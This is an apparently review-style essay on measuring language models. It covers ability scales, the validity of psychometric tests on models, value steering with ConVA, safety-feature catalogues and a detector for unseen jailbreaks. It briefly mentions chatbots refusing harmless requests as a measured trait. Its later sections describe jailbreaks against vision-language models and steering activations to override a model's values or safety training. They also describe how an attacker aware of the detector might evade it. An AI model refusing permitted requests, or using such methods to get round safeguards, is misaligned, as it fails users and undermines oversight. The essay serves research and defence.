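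A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't exceed that level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. Adding hard questions to the test would lower its average mark but should leave this score about the same. Other models' results don't affect the score either, which is an advantage over factor analysis. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors found in language models changed within months as researchers studied different models, and they cite the three-factor result as an example.

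To test whether the question ratings predict which questions a model will get right, they trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, adding a nineteenth rating for how hard the answer is to guess. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The averages below give more weight to stronger models.

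| Questions from | Predictor using ratings | Fine-tuned Llama model | Predictor using word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have no advantage over a fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on unfamiliar ones, as the 2023 paper suggested constructs might. People can also read the ratings, which lets them investigate a failed prediction. Still, 0.75 is well short of confident prediction, and the figure on new benchmarks was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on new benchmarks to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. Each predictor also learned from thousands of graded answers by the model whose performance it predicts.

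Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the preprint, the AUROCs for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and about 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions, so the 88 per cent figure should be read with care.

The results support the complaint about validity more strongly. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also relies a good deal on several other abilities, and some benchmarks for reasoning about time contain almost no hard questions. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on another because the tests demand very different levels of ability.

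Other researchers have found the scales useful too. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of them to choose 2 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, then used those questions to predict models' scores on the whole benchmark with an average error of 2.9 per cent. A rival method based on item response theory needed results from 319 earlier models.

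### Do psychological tests of models measure anything?

General Scales measures what models can do. The later evidence is much less encouraging for psychometric tests of personality and values, which concern how models tend to behave.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a human trait. They point out that a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They want evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that people and models with the same level of a trait would give the same pattern of answers. Without it, even an average score similar to people's is meaningless. Many questionnaires mix statements that indicate a trait with ones that indicate its opposite, so a model that gives the same answer to everything scores near the middle of the scale, where most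 people are.

This is close to the warning in the 2023 paper, and both papers call for tests designed for AI. But Sühr and colleagues are more critical of constructs inferred from benchmarks. A new "intelligence" test may agree with older ones only because they all track how much computation went into training. The researchers grant that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, since rankings often stay the same when a test is rebuilt from scratch, even though the scores change.

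The most damaging numbers come from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models 29 human measures of personality and attitudes to risk. Anxious people tend to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so across people the average answers to the two kinds of statement are negatively correlated. If respondents differ mainly in how readily they pick high numbers, the correlation is positive. In their model, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from this response bias is

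(1 + ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism it was −0.82 in humans, which gives a share of 9 per cent, and +0.68 in models, which gives 84 per cent. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models.

A standard reliability check can miss this. On measures with few or no reversed statements, the models' answers were so consistent that psychologists would normally take them as evidence of a real trait, but the consistency disappeared on balanced measures.

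By contrast, *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that answers from GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 passed tests of convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, and that newer models did better than their predecessors. Meyer and colleagues also found less bias in the proprietary models, though still more than in people. But several of the statistics in *AI Psychometrics* measure how consistent answers are with one another, which response bias can inflate, so I would give more weight to the larger study by Meyer and colleagues. That study covered only personality and risk, not values, and tested each model only in its default state.

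Tests written for AI can have the same problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The models' answers formed five highly reliable factors. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves, and the correlation for caution was slightly negative.

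That result is stronger evidence against questionnaires than against psychometrics. The validation stage in the 2023 paper is meant to identify tests like this one, which are reliable but predict almost nothing. The human ratings also correlated with ratings by other language models, at 0.51 on average, so there were real differences in behaviour to measure. To find out how cautious a model is, evaluators should have people rate its behaviour.

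### Testing the tests of explanations

Wang's group at Renmin has applied the same checks to a different kind of measurement. Researchers who study the inside of a language model look for concepts in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They may conclude, for example, that a certain pattern stands for compass directions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked how to tell whether such an explanation is good in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. Wang is the paper's last and corresponding author.

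They measured two constructs. Faithfulness is how well a concept reflects what the model computes. They estimated it by altering or removing the concept and seeing how much the output changed. Readability is whether people can understand the concept. Their preferred measure of readability is the similarity in meaning among the words most strongly linked to the concept.

Li and colleagues then repeated each measurement, compared results across subsets of the data and required a reliability of at least 0.9. Four measures failed, including a popular method in which a language model writes an explanation of the concept and then uses it to predict where the concept will be active.

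To test validity, they compared the readability measures with ratings by three people. The word-similarity measure had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.70 on the words that activate a concept and 0.80 on the words the concept makes the model more likely to produce. The rejected language-model method scored 0.67 and 0.12. It failed the reliability check but did nearly as well as the word-similarity measure on the first test, which suggests that the 0.9 threshold excludes some useful measures.

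Faithfulness is harder to validate because nobody has an independent record of what the model actually computes. The faithfulness measures agreed only moderately with one another, at about 0.5, and had little correlation with readability, which is expected if the two constructs are distinct. Most of the analysis used one layer of Pythia-70M, a tiny model, with further checks on other layers and on GPT-2. The ranking of measures may not hold for large models, but the procedure can be repeated on them.

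### Does the warning apply to human values?

In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need values such as security and conformity, which they take from Schwartz's theory. Their own warning seems to apply to this suggestion. Schwartz derived the ten values from the needs of human beings, who have bodies, must cooperate, and depend on their groups to survive. A language model has no obvious equivalent of these needs, so there is little reason to assume that it has the same ten motivations.

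The best reply is that aligning a model with Schwartz's values doesn't require the model to have them. FULCRA scores responses by the values they support or oppose, without relying on the model's description of itself. Similarly, a critic can call a novel cruel without believing that the book has motives. The alignment target also describes what people want from AI, and Schwartz's theory was developed for people.

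I think this reply succeeds for labelling text and for choosing a target. It doesn't justify the stronger claim that a value score reveals a lasting disposition that evaluators could use to predict what the model will do elsewhere, or the assumption that values which conflict in people also conflict in models. Ye and colleagues found that the ten-value structure fits models' scores poorly, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

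A defender could answer that strict measurement invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' cultural values, notes that a well-known index of human values fails this requirement even across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. That is a fair objection to ruling out a test solely because it lacks invariance, but it is not evidence that the values carry over to AI.

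Such evidence would have to come from testing how well value scores predict behavior. Researchers could score several models' values on everyday questions and have people who don't know the scores rate the same models' conduct on very different tasks. They could then check whether the ten value scores predict the ratings better than a single safety score does. If they don't, Schwartz's values could still be used to describe what people want from AI, but evaluators would need other constructs to predict what it will do.

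## Finding values and safety concepts inside a model

Ratings of a model's behavior cover only the situations someone thought to test. Researchers can also study the computations that produce its answers. Wang did this with simpler systems for years before applying the approach to the values of language models.

### Explanations for users and developers

A recommender system may suggest a restaurant without explaining why. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Explainable Recommendation* (2018), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a second system to explain such suggestions, using sentences chosen according to what each user tends to pay attention to. It works with any recommender, and people found its explanations significantly more useful than those of rival methods. A useful explanation can still misdescribe how the recommender made its choice. Wang's group later addressed this problem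 by measuring readability and faithfulness separately.

In *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how the intermediate layers of a neural network use information about each input word. They applied the same measure to four widely used kinds of model. Roughly, if changing a word barely changes what a layer computes, the layer has kept little information about that word.

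DeepNLPVis, a visual tool for people who build text classifiers, extended this measure to show which class a word counts towards and how words combine into phrases. Li, Wang and colleagues first surveyed 38 developers (*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, 2022). With their existing tools, 79 per cent found it hard to identify problems in their training data, and half found it hard to tell why a model got certain examples wrong. DeepNLPVis lets developers go from a chart of all the model's errors to a single sentence and then to a single word. They could see, for example, whether a classifier follows the structure of a long review or just counts its positive and negative words.

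Wang's later work on language models kept the layer-by-layer approach and still sought one method that suits many models. Researchers studying values need a way to find ideas as well as trace words, because a sentence about saving money for emergencies expresses security without using the word.

### Turning a concept into a direction

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-2-7b, for instance, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token in each. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

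Suppose researchers run a hundred texts that express a concept through the model, and a hundred that don't. At a given layer, this produces two clouds of points. If a flat boundary separates the clouds, a simple classifier can find it:

P(concept) = σ(w · e + b),

where e is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned offset and σ again squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w also define a direction. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the texts that have the concept. This direction is a concept activation vector, a technique that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018.

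When the concept is a value, the result is a value direction. Wang and co-authors call it a "value vector", which is different from FULCRA's ten scores. The method assumes that the model represents the value along a straight line. It also depends heavily on the choice of texts, because the classifier will use any difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to the value.

### Why "security" came to mean digital security

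*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* introduced a method called ConVA, and Wang is one of its two corresponding authors. Jin, Li, Wang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote security and 100 that resist it. The sentences in favour often used words like "online", "digital" and "financial", while those against often used "social", "individual" and "policies". The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent content words. A classifier trained on these texts could separate them by topic and learn very little about security in Schwartz's sense, which includes the safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself.

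They therefore had GPT-4o write the texts in pairs. It first wrote 100 examples that express the value, varying between first and third person and between statements and questions. It then rewrote each one so that the person acts on the opposite value, keeping the setting and sentence structure as similar as possible. For example, one text might describe someone who puts a bonus into savings to protect the family, and the other someone who puts it into a risky venture for the excitement. They also told GPT-4o to justify the second person's behaviour. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned to separate approval from disapproval.

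With the paired texts, the two sides shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, including "financial" and "family". The words unique to each side were now more relevant, such as "safe" and "secure" on one and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged 95 to 99 per cent of them suitable.

The researchers also checked which tokens each direction corresponds to in a late layer of Llama-3-8B. The tokens for achievement included "perseverance" and "persistence", and those for hedonism included "indulge" and "treats". The results for power were much worse, with "however", "lifetime" and a programming term in the top ten alongside "politician". The first token for security was "Installing", which could refer to burglar alarms or to software, so some of the original bias may remain.

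A hundred pairs is very little data, though Jin and colleagues consider it sufficient. On Qwen2.5-14B, using only 80 of the pairs made no difference to control over hedonism and stimulation, but reduced success by about 13 to 40 per cent for achievement and power. Adding more pairs might therefore also change the results, at least for those two values.

### The smallest sufficient push

ConVA uses the value direction to change what the model writes without retraining it. As the model processes a text, the classifier at each layer estimates the probability that the activations express the target value. ConVA changes the activations only if this estimate is below a required probability, and it moves them along the value direction just far enough to reach it. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the required probability ranged from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security. Moving along the value direction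 changes the activations as little as possible because that direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

An earlier method, contrastive activation addition, pushes the model's activations by a fixed amount that the user has to choose. A small push may have no effect, while a large one can garble the text, as in one answer about traditional holidays that repeatedly called them "holays". ConVA adjusts the push for each token and skips layers where the classifier is less than about 90 per cent accurate. It also skips the last five layers, where changes tended to make the writing less fluent.

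Most questions have nothing to do with the target value, and a model pushed towards tradition should still answer questions about astronomy normally. ConVA therefore has a gate, a separate small model that scores how relevant a question is to the value. When the score is below a threshold, ConVA does nothing. The threshold was 0.6 for achievement and 0.007 for hedonism, so applying the method to a new value may take a fair amount of tuning.

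### What the tests found

For each of Schwartz's ten values, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions that set the value against something else. In the main human test, three people read Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to 100 of these questions, ten per value, and judged whether each answer favoured the target value.

| Share of answers favouring the target value | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30% | 40% | 43% |
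| Contrastive activation addition | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| ConVA | 79% | 87% | 83% |

The raters agreed closely with one another, and their majority judgement matched GPT-4o's in 94 per cent of cases. The raters also found 99 to 100 per cent of ConVA's answers fluent, compared with 85 or 86 per cent of those from contrastive activation addition.

But the prompting baseline was weak. The prompt said the model had "a high level of" the value, defined the value in a few words and then asked the question. Llama-2-7b-chat often responds to a dilemma by listing pros and cons, which counts as a failure here. A prompt that also instructed the model to take a side might have narrowed the gap.

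The test also rewards one-sided advice. One achievement question is whether to pursue high performance at work even if it harms physical and mental health, and the model has to lean towards yes to succeed. ConVA's score therefore measures control over a value, and a model with a perfect score could still give terrible advice.

Jin and colleagues used four general-knowledge tasks from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to test whether ConVA damages the model's other abilities. Without the gate, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.272, close to the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing. With the gate, it fell only to 0.455, because the gate prevents most of the damage by turning the push off. Since some loss remains, the abstract's phrase "without hurting LLM performance" slightly overstates the result. The researchers chose the four tasks as unrelated to the ten values, but one of them is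 business ethics, so opening the gate may have been appropriate for some of the questions.

ConVA succeeded about as often when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejects the target value as it did without such a prompt. Developers could use this to defend against users who try to talk a model out of its values. But anyone with access to the model's activations could control its values in the same way, and according to the ethics statement, people could use this kind of technique to produce biased or illegal content.

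The researchers repeated the automated tests on eight more models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B. ConVA had the highest success rate for most values on each model. The average relative improvement was 41 per cent on Mistral-7B and 98.5 per cent on Vicuna-13B. For Llama-3-8B and the five Qwen models, the gains over the best rival ranged from 14 to 41 per cent, although the paper gives only five figures for these six models. It reports the human ratings, the knowledge tests and the opposing prompts only for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. The evidence that ConVA can control larger models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so without side effects.

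ConVA also needs little compute. Finding one direction takes less than about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while fine-tuning on FULCRA took up to ten hours on a data-centre card and performed far worse. However, that baseline was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues did not compare ConVA directly with BaseAlign. They also scored individual answers rather than conversations, and Liscio and colleagues found that steering can fade over a conversation.

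### Neighbours and opposites

Once each value has a direction, researchers can compare the directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If models organise values as Schwartz says people do, neighbouring values should have similar directions and opposing values should point away from each other.

At the fifteenth layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, the first half of this prediction held up fairly well. Values within each of Schwartz's four groups tended to have similar directions. But so did some values that the theory treats as opposites, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned some of the relationships among human values from its training data but doesn't reproduce the human value system, and they warn that the mismatch could lead to unpredictable risks.

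Part of the similarity may come from how the texts were made. For every value, the instructions called for characters who act on it and suggested a "satisfying conclusion" that reinforces the theme. The ten directions may therefore share a component that reflects purposeful people getting good results more than any particular value, which would make all ten look more alike, even those for opposing values. Researchers could test this by building directions from texts with the same kind of plot but no connection to Schwartz's values, and removing whatever these share with the value directions.

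Because of this overlap, pushing activations towards security also moves them some way along the direction for self-direction. The reported tests score each answer only on its target value, so they can't show whether strengthening one value changes the other nine.

ConVA trains its classifier on stories about people who act on a value such as security, so the direction it finds shows that the model can recognise that value in a text. Pushing the model along that direction makes it recommend security, which is evidence that the direction also affects behaviour. But a model may represent security well without having any standing preference for it, so "internal value alignment" is a strong name for this result.

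Jin and colleagues report three other limits. ConVA controls one value at a time, whereas BaseAlign can target a whole profile of values. In preliminary experiments, existing methods for combining several concepts did not reliably give each value the intended weight. ConVA also controlled power less well than other values. The researchers suspect that the models are the cause, since rival methods had the same trouble, but the odd tokens associated with power suggest that the direction itself may be poor. Finally, a value may not lie along a single line. Other researchers have found that models represent some features, such as the hours of the day, in at least two dimensions.

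### A catalogue of safety features

The group has also studied how safety works inside models. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, which Wang co-authored, reported in April 2024 that attackers could overcome the safety training of the models it tested, and called for stronger protection. Two papers published in 2026 address how to protect models.

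Researchers must choose a concept before they can find its concept activation vector. With a sparse autoencoder, they find features first and work out afterwards what each one represents. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

This is difficult for safety because dangerous topics are a small part of ordinary text, so an autoencoder may learn few detailed features about them. Explaining features also takes a lot of computation, because a language model usually has to write each explanation and then test its predictions.

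*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), on which Wang is the last of nine authors, addresses both problems. It introduces a score for identifying the most promising autoencoders before anyone explains their features, and it cuts the cost of interpretation by 55 per cent by running the prediction test on segments of text. The team released a public set of autoencoders with explanations for 1,758 safety-related features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror.

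An auditor could use such a catalogue to see which specific concepts are active when a model handles a risky request, instead of getting a single verdict of safe or unsafe. But the count of 1,758 explanations doesn't show how many important features are missing or whether the model relies on the labelled ones. The 55 per cent figure refers to lower cost, not higher accuracy. Such explanations also need careful checking, given the reliability problem that Wang's group found in 2024.

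The choice of areas also matters. Almost everyone would list violence as a safety risk, but people disagree a great deal about when political content is dangerous and when it is legitimate speech. A feature for politics can be as useful to a censor as to a developer trying to prevent incitement. The FULCRA paper's criticism that risk lists are culturally biased applies here.

### Detecting attacks that the detector has not seen

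A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Models that accept images as well as text are especially vulnerable, because an attacker can use the picture, the words or both. Detectors trained on known attacks tend to miss new ones. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector without showing it any attacks in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. Wang is the corresponding author, and the paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2026.

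The method first trains a linear classifier at each layer to separate ordinary questions from openly unsafe ones, using 100 of each. Each classifier then estimates the probability that a new input is unsafe. On average, the estimates for attacks fall between those for ordinary questions and those for openly unsafe ones.

Although the averages differ, the ranges of values for safe inputs and attacks overlapped by more than 40 per cent at a typical layer, so no simple cut-off separates them well. The second step therefore uses the whole pattern across layers. An ordinary autoencoder, rather than a sparse one, learns to compress and rebuild the lists of probabilities from 320 safe inputs. Because it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, a large error is a sign of an attack.

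Liang and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on three open models. AUROC here is the chance that an attack scores higher than a safe input.

| Model | AUROC | Best rival | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.823 | 49% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.941 | 76% | 65% |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.829 | 72% | 18% |

The detector is fast, taking 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, and on average it beats its rivals by both measures. But a third measure, reported only in the appendix, is a better guide to how it would work in practice. When allowed to flag just 1 per cent of safe inputs, the detector missed between a quarter and half of all attacks. It caught no attacks of one type, MML, on any of the three models, despite an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.96 on that type. Those attacks scored higher than most safe inputs, which explains the high AUROC, but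 lower than the most unusual 1 per cent, so the detector missed them.

Catching MML takes a looser threshold. The researchers' suggested setting, chosen so that about 10 per cent of a set of safe inputs would exceed it, detects MML well. On a service that handles a million requests a day, it would also flag roughly 100,000 safe ones. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms. At that rate, if 1,000 of the million requests were attacks and the detector caught 76 per cent of them, only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. That accuracy might be enough to trigger a second, more careful check, but not to block users automatically.

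The detector may also be responding partly to an unfamiliar style rather than to an attempt to deceive the model. The safe inputs in the test data came from one collection, while the attacks came from others and often used unusual pictures, such as flowcharts. Testing the detector on harmless flowcharts would help to settle this.

The six attacks were "unseen" only in the sense that the detector was not trained on them. Their designers also did not know about the detector. An attacker who knows how it works could try to keep the pattern across layers looking normal while still getting a harmful answer, and the published results don't show how hard that would be.
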